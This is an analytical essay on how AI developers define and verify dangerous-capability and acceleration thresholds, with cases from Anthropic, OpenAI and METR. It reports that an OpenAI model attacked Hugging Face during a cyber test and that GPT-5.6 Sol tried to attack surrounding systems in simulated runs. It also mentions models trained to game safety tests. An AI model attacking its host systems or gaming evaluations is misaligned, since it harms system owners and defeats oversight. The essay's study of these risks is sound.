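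Exercises and outside tests suggest that these models are highly capable. LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* reports that an earlier version, Mythos Preview, completed a 32-step network intrusion exercise and found 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the capabilities of Mythos 5 and the safeguards against cyber misuse. After internal and external attempts to defeat those safeguards, Anthropic judged that breaking them was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

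### What has happened outside the tests

Real use has confirmed that models can find flaws in working software. Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected defenders access to Mythos models, found 10,000 critical flaws in a month, according to The Next Web. That is an impressive result for defence, but it doesn't show how often an attacker could use such flaws against an organisation watching for intruders.

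More direct evidence comes from July 2026, when an OpenAI model attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber test. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not designated any earlier model as Critical, so it had rated the attacking model no higher than High. Whether or not the attack met the disputed definition of Critical, it shows that a model rated below the top level can cause real harm if its surroundings aren't secure. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack.

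A capability rating also doesn't measure how a model tends to behave. When OpenAI simulated the conditions of the incident without cyber safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra, the more capable model, never did.

Evidence of deliberate misuse is of little use for judging the strongest models. Anthropic (2026) described notable cases it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations and biological misuse. Apart from one case of illicit copying, none involved Fable or Mythos-class models. This could be because the safeguards worked, few bad actors had access, or Anthropic did not detect the misuse, so it isn't evidence that the models lack the abilities found in testing.

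### Acting before the answer is known

The case for precautionary classification is that unnecessary safeguards cost money and block some legitimate work, while missing safeguards could contribute to many deaths. If there is a 5% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, safeguards are worthwhile as long as the harm they would prevent in that case is more than 20 times as large as the expense and lost work. Unnecessary safeguards are also easier to correct, because a company can relax them later but can't undo an attack.

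Safeguards can still hinder legitimate work, especially in biology, where the same research can lead to a weapon or a medicine. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug developed from a component of snake venom. A filter that blocks questions about toxins may also block useful medical research. In cybersecurity, OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

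Another objection is that a precautionary label doesn't show whether the model has the capability. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution in July 2025, and did the same with Astra fourteen months later. If a future model clearly could guide a novice through making a weapon, calling it High would not alert the public to the change.

Precaution can also weaken the incentive to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic says that when its safeguards already keep the risk low, it may examine this question in less detail, because its overall assessment depends less on the answer. This is a reasonable use of limited staff, but the evidence may stop improving once the safeguards are in place. Policymakers and other developers still need that evidence, since they may have to make decisions about models that lack the same safeguards.

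A company can take precautions and keep investigating. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, it strengthened its safeguards, and within 25 days it found that Astra did have them. In biology, OpenAI was still waiting in September 2026 for laboratory studies that might change its precautionary classification. Laboratory trials take much longer than attacks on test software, so biological precautions are likely to stay in place longer, which gives companies more reason to keep funding the trials that could settle the question.

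## Defining and verifying an AI threshold

Precautionary safeguards protect people while a threshold is in doubt, but someone still has to define the threshold and decide whether a model has crossed it. Other fields have learned to state what the system being tested includes, date the baseline it is compared with, check that proxy measures track what they stand for, set criteria in advance, appoint panels to judge claims, and separate early signals from confirmed results. Each practice can help with AI, though some need changes.

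### What the definition has to include

A threshold has to specify the boundary of the system under test. For a dangerous capability, that means specifying which tools the model may use, how much computing time it gets, how many copies work together, and whether its safeguards are on. A threshold for the pace of progress has to specify whose progress counts, because that choice can change the result. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer.

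Anthropic and OpenAI already tie some of their comparators to a specific date, but the old conditions become harder to reconstruct each year. A company can avoid part of this problem by recording the comparator's performance while it can. If OpenAI had timed its researchers on a set of standard tasks in 2024, it could now compare those times with their times on similar tasks using AI, instead of guessing how long the work would have taken without it.

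Anyone who bases a threshold on a proxy test should state how evaluators validated the test, which step between the test and the real capability remains unverified, and at what score the test stops being informative. Evaluators can't validate a weapons-planning test against real weapons, but they could check whether people whose plans score well also do better at harmless laboratory work. They would still have to assume that people who do better at that work would also be better able to build a weapon.

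Setting the criteria beforehand includes choosing the method of analysis, as Microsoft's gap protocol showed. Epoch AI compared seven ways of describing the trend in AI capabilities, including a straight line, a line with a break in it and several smooth curves. The choice affects whether progress counts as "twice as fast". Suppose the rate of progress rises steadily from 10 to 20 points a year over three years. A line fitted to the first two years has a slope of about 13, and a line fitted to the third has a slope of about 18. The rate has doubled, but the second slope is only about 1.4 times the first.

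Anthropic's phrase "observe or expect" combines a confirmed result and an early signal in one threshold. To separate them into two levels, the early level needs a probability and a time limit, and the confirmed level needs a measured result. If a panel is to judge either level, the threshold must also specify who appoints the panel, what it may read and what it must publish.

### An acceleration threshold, rewritten

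Anthropic's current threshold covers a doubling of AI progress that is plausibly due in substantial part to automation. The version below settles some of the questions this wording leaves open, using numbers that are only illustrative.

Anthropic reaches the confirmed level when a named capability index has risen at least twice as fast over the past twelve months as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The deciding body's best estimate must also be that AI caused at least half of that acceleration. The index covers all of Anthropic's general-purpose models, released or not, and dates each model from the day most staff could use it. The rate for each period is the slope of a straight line fitted to that period's scores. Anthropic reaches the early level when the deciding body sees at least a 20% chance of reaching the confirmed level within six months. Each ruling expires after three months.

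The dating rule comes from METR's assessment. Brinsa points out that dating models by the day they reach most employees puts unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. It also prevents a company from appearing to slow down by postponing a launch.

The attribution clause means that if the rate has exactly doubled, then without AI it would have been at most 1.5 times the baseline. This is the hardest part to verify, because METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration was a guess. Anthropic could get better evidence by withholding its newest model from randomly chosen research teams for a few weeks and comparing their results with other teams'. This would test the cause directly, though Anthropic would lose some research and the test would miss benefits that take months to appear.

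Based on METR's published figures, Anthropic would probably have been at the early level in November 2026 but not at the confirmed level, because the fitted rate was 1.9. It would probably have reached the early level by August, when one of its leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. Its statement that progress had not yet accelerated "by a factor of 2" would then have applied only to the confirmed level and would not have been a reason to postpone early measures.

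### Incentives, secrecy and speed

Fusion and quantum teams gain from announcing success, so the main danger is that they will announce it too early. But crossing an AI threshold brings duties, which can lead a developer to announce it too late.

But claims of great capability also attract investors. METR's assessment appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Evidence that a company is improving its models twice as fast as before can both worry regulators and impress shareholders.

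On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and would delay part of its next model's training by at least six weeks. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic's shares had dipped below their initial price of $83 the week before, but rose about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's trading doesn't show why people bought, but the rise is evidence against assuming that caution always costs a developer money.

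The balance of these incentives can vary between documents. In a share prospectus, a company has a legal reason to disclose risks, since investors can sue over serious omissions. In a safety report, the same disclosure may bring new obligations. Anthropic declared its threshold met in a share filing. Zinner noticed that it also removed from the filing a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Outsiders therefore can't correct for a developer's bias by assuming it always favors the same conclusion.

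Secrecy makes any bias harder to detect. Google published the circuits that its challengers later simulated, and Legg found faults in Microsoft's test by running its public code. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check most of the evidence of acceleration in this way. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

The models also change faster than outsiders can review them. METR published its review of Anthropic's August report on 5 November, nearly four months after the report's cut-off date of 15 July. Anthropic's system card for a newer model is dated four days after the review. A panel that took eleven years to credit the discovery of an element could still be useful, because the element had not changed. An AI panel that took even a tenth of that time would mostly judge models that had already been replaced.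 Rulings under the rewritten threshold therefore lapse.

### Acting without certainty

Developers often have to decide before they can confirm that a model has crossed a threshold, so they need a rule for how much doubt to accept. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, C the loss from acting if it hasn't, and L the loss from not acting if it has.

Expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × C

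Expected cost of not acting = p × L

Acting is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means:

p > C ÷ (C + L)

L is the harm that acting would prevent, minus the cost of acting. If L equals C, the developer should act only when the probability exceeds 50%. A larger L lowers the probability required.

METR's published estimate can serve as an example. Its central value was 1.9, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. A confidence interval isn't itself a probability distribution for the true rate, so using it this way requires an assumption. One option is to treat the true rate as equally likely to be above or below 1.9, with a log-normal spread on each side (a bell curve in the logarithm of the rate) and a 2.5% chance of a value beyond each end of the interval. The chance of a rate of at least 2 then follows from the upper side:

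Spread = ln(2.8 ÷ 1.9) ÷ 1.96 ≈ 0.20

Distance to the threshold = ln(2 ÷ 1.9) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 0.26 standard deviations

Probability of a rate of at least 2 ≈ 40%

Other assumptions give different results.

| Assumption | Chance that the rate has doubled | Act if L is more than |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on 1.9, with the reported 95% interval | About 40% | 1.5 × C |
| One log-normal curve fitted to the ends of the interval, which centres it on 2.05 | About 56% | 0.8 × C |
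| Half the weight on the first row, half on the all-developer estimate of 1.4 with the same spread | About 22% | 3.6 × C |

The table includes the third row because METR's interval covers only the uncertainty in the models' scores, not the choice of which models to include. The table leaves out two parts of Anthropic's threshold. AI must be a substantial cause of the doubling, which lowers the probability of meeting the threshold, but an expected doubling also counts, which raises it. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

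Under all three assumptions, a measure is worth taking if L is at least four times C. Keeping better logs of AI development probably meets that condition, because it costs little. A long pause costs far more, so whether it is justified could depend on the choice between 22% and 56%. A developer should therefore apply the rule to each measure separately, so reaching a threshold needn't trigger every safeguard at once.

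The rule is only as reliable as its estimates of C and L, and nobody can estimate the harm from a catastrophe well. L should include only the harm that the measure would prevent before the next chance to decide, which may be small if a conclusive test is a week away. If L could include every imaginable disaster, the rule would justify almost any measure, even at a tiny probability.

The threshold under this rule also depends on who decides. Suppose the loss from a catastrophe, L, is ten times the cost of delay, C. Society as a whole should act once the probability exceeds 9%. But a developer bears most of the cost of delay, while a catastrophe would mostly harm other people. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the loss, it would do best for itself by waiting until the probability exceeded 50%, and it could do so while reporting its evidence honestly.

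### Who could decide

| Decider | Access to evidence | Who pays | Who can limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete | The developer | Its own board |
| A hired evaluator | Whatever the contract allows | The developer | The developer, by refusing access or ending the contract |
| Embedded evaluators | Close to an employee's | Donors or the developer | The developer, by refusing requests or redacting evidence |
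| A regulator | Whatever the law can compel | The public, or a charge on the industry | Courts and legislators |
| An independent panel | Whatever its founding agreement allows | Whoever sets it up | Whoever can change that agreement |

A developer can decide quickly and with the most information, and it can build in some internal checks. Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic shows unredacted Risk Reports to staff with regular clearance, lets employees report suspected violations anonymously, and has an outside party check once a year whether it has followed its main procedures. But following the procedures doesn't guarantee a correct decision.

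An outside evaluator can examine a company's reasoning. In May 2026, METR published two reviews of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, one of the original text and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections (METR, 2026). It recommended that readers refer to the first. This approach is a good model for handling corrections because the company could improve its report without erasing the record of its errors.

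Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company and can see models before release. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving them lasting, employee-like access and cited the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported in October that Anthropic had admitted six METR evaluators and could not veto publication of their conclusions. The company can still redact the evidence behind those conclusions.

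Payment is harder to settle. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess, but Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. It also concedes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

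METR takes donations instead of fees, but it still depends on the companies for access. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. During the 2026 assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR disclosed that a member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

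In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He adds that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

Gyges is right about authority, and the comparison with bank supervisors fails on this point because a bank can't dismiss its regulator. But he underrates how much an evaluator can inform a decision by publishing, even without the power to make it. METR told the public that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration, and Anthropic declared the threshold met five days later. METR's report may not have caused that decision, but it made the earlier wording much harder to defend.

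Redaction needs its own rules. At a minimum, evaluators should have the right METR had with Anthropic, to disclose that the company had removed material and whether their findings depended on that material. A third party could also rule on disputed redactions, and the company could be required to publish the material after a year or so, when it would be less useful to competitors. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that openness is also needed because outsiders can't distinguish a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one if they see only the verdict.

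### The panel for artificial general intelligence

For years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the companies once planned to have a panel judge whether it had. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how the test changed. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A 2023 agreement reportedly required systems capable of earning the maximum profits owed to early investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure, but a narrow and very profitable product could meet that test.

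In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and its rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The two companies had opposite interests in whether a declaration was verified, so a neutral judge made sense.

The panel lost its apparent purpose within six months. Under an agreement of 27 April 2026, OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, subject to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel, and Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead.

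Replacing a disputed milestone with fixed dates is sensible in a commercial contract but wouldn't work for a safety threshold, because a dangerous capability may arrive on any date. The panel also had two features that a safety panel should avoid. It could rule only after OpenAI had declared AGI, so it would have had no role if OpenAI made no declaration. The companies it served could also agree to make it unnecessary.

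A safety panel should therefore be established by law and be able to open a case itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, compared with Anthropic's voluntary 14. A panel could decide which models the wait applies to.

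The most promising arrangement combines several of these bodies. Embedded evaluators would gather the evidence, a regulator would appoint the panel and fund it through a charge on all large developers, and the panel would rule within a fixed period, perhaps 30 days. It could read everything and publish its reasons, as the element panels did, while withholding technical details. The developer could appeal to a court or a second panel, but its safeguards would stay in place until the appeal ended. The main risks are that the regulator would struggle to find experts without industry ties and that a government might pressure the panel.

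### Gaming and discretion

A precise threshold gives a developer a number to stay below. Anthropic could hold its measured speed-up at 1.9 by leaving a strong model out of the index, or by giving that model to only a few researchers so that it never had a date of general staff access. A developer could also train its models to do well on safety tests without making them safer. Cotra warns that it is already hard to tell whether training has taught models to game behavioural tests.

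Developers can exploit a vague threshold by choosing a favourable reading of its words, just as they can exploit a precise one by choosing a favourable number, but precision at least makes the choice visible. The best protection is to let a precise score trigger a ruling but never clear a developer by itself. For example, a rate of 2 would trigger a ruling automatically, but a rate of 1.9 wouldn't clear the company if evaluators found a small team using a powerful model. This would produce more false alarms, which is tolerable if the first measures impose little burden. Evaluators should also keep some of their tests secret from developers.

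The weakness of flexible thresholds is that a developer that interprets "substantial" or "plausible" is judging its own case. The panels that judged claims to new elements used a flexible standard, "beyond reasonable doubt", but did not let laboratories reinterpret it for themselves. AI thresholds also need some flexibility. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, and that companies' claims are still too imprecise to verify. Fixing detailed tests too early could therefore lock in poor ones.

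A developer could still rewrite a threshold just before a model reaches it. To guard against this, an outside body could approve each revision, with stricter wording taking effect immediately and looser wording only after six months. If it wasn't clear whether a revision was stricter or looser, as with Anthropic's May 2026 edit to its novel-weapons threshold, the developer would have to judge models under both versions in the meantime.
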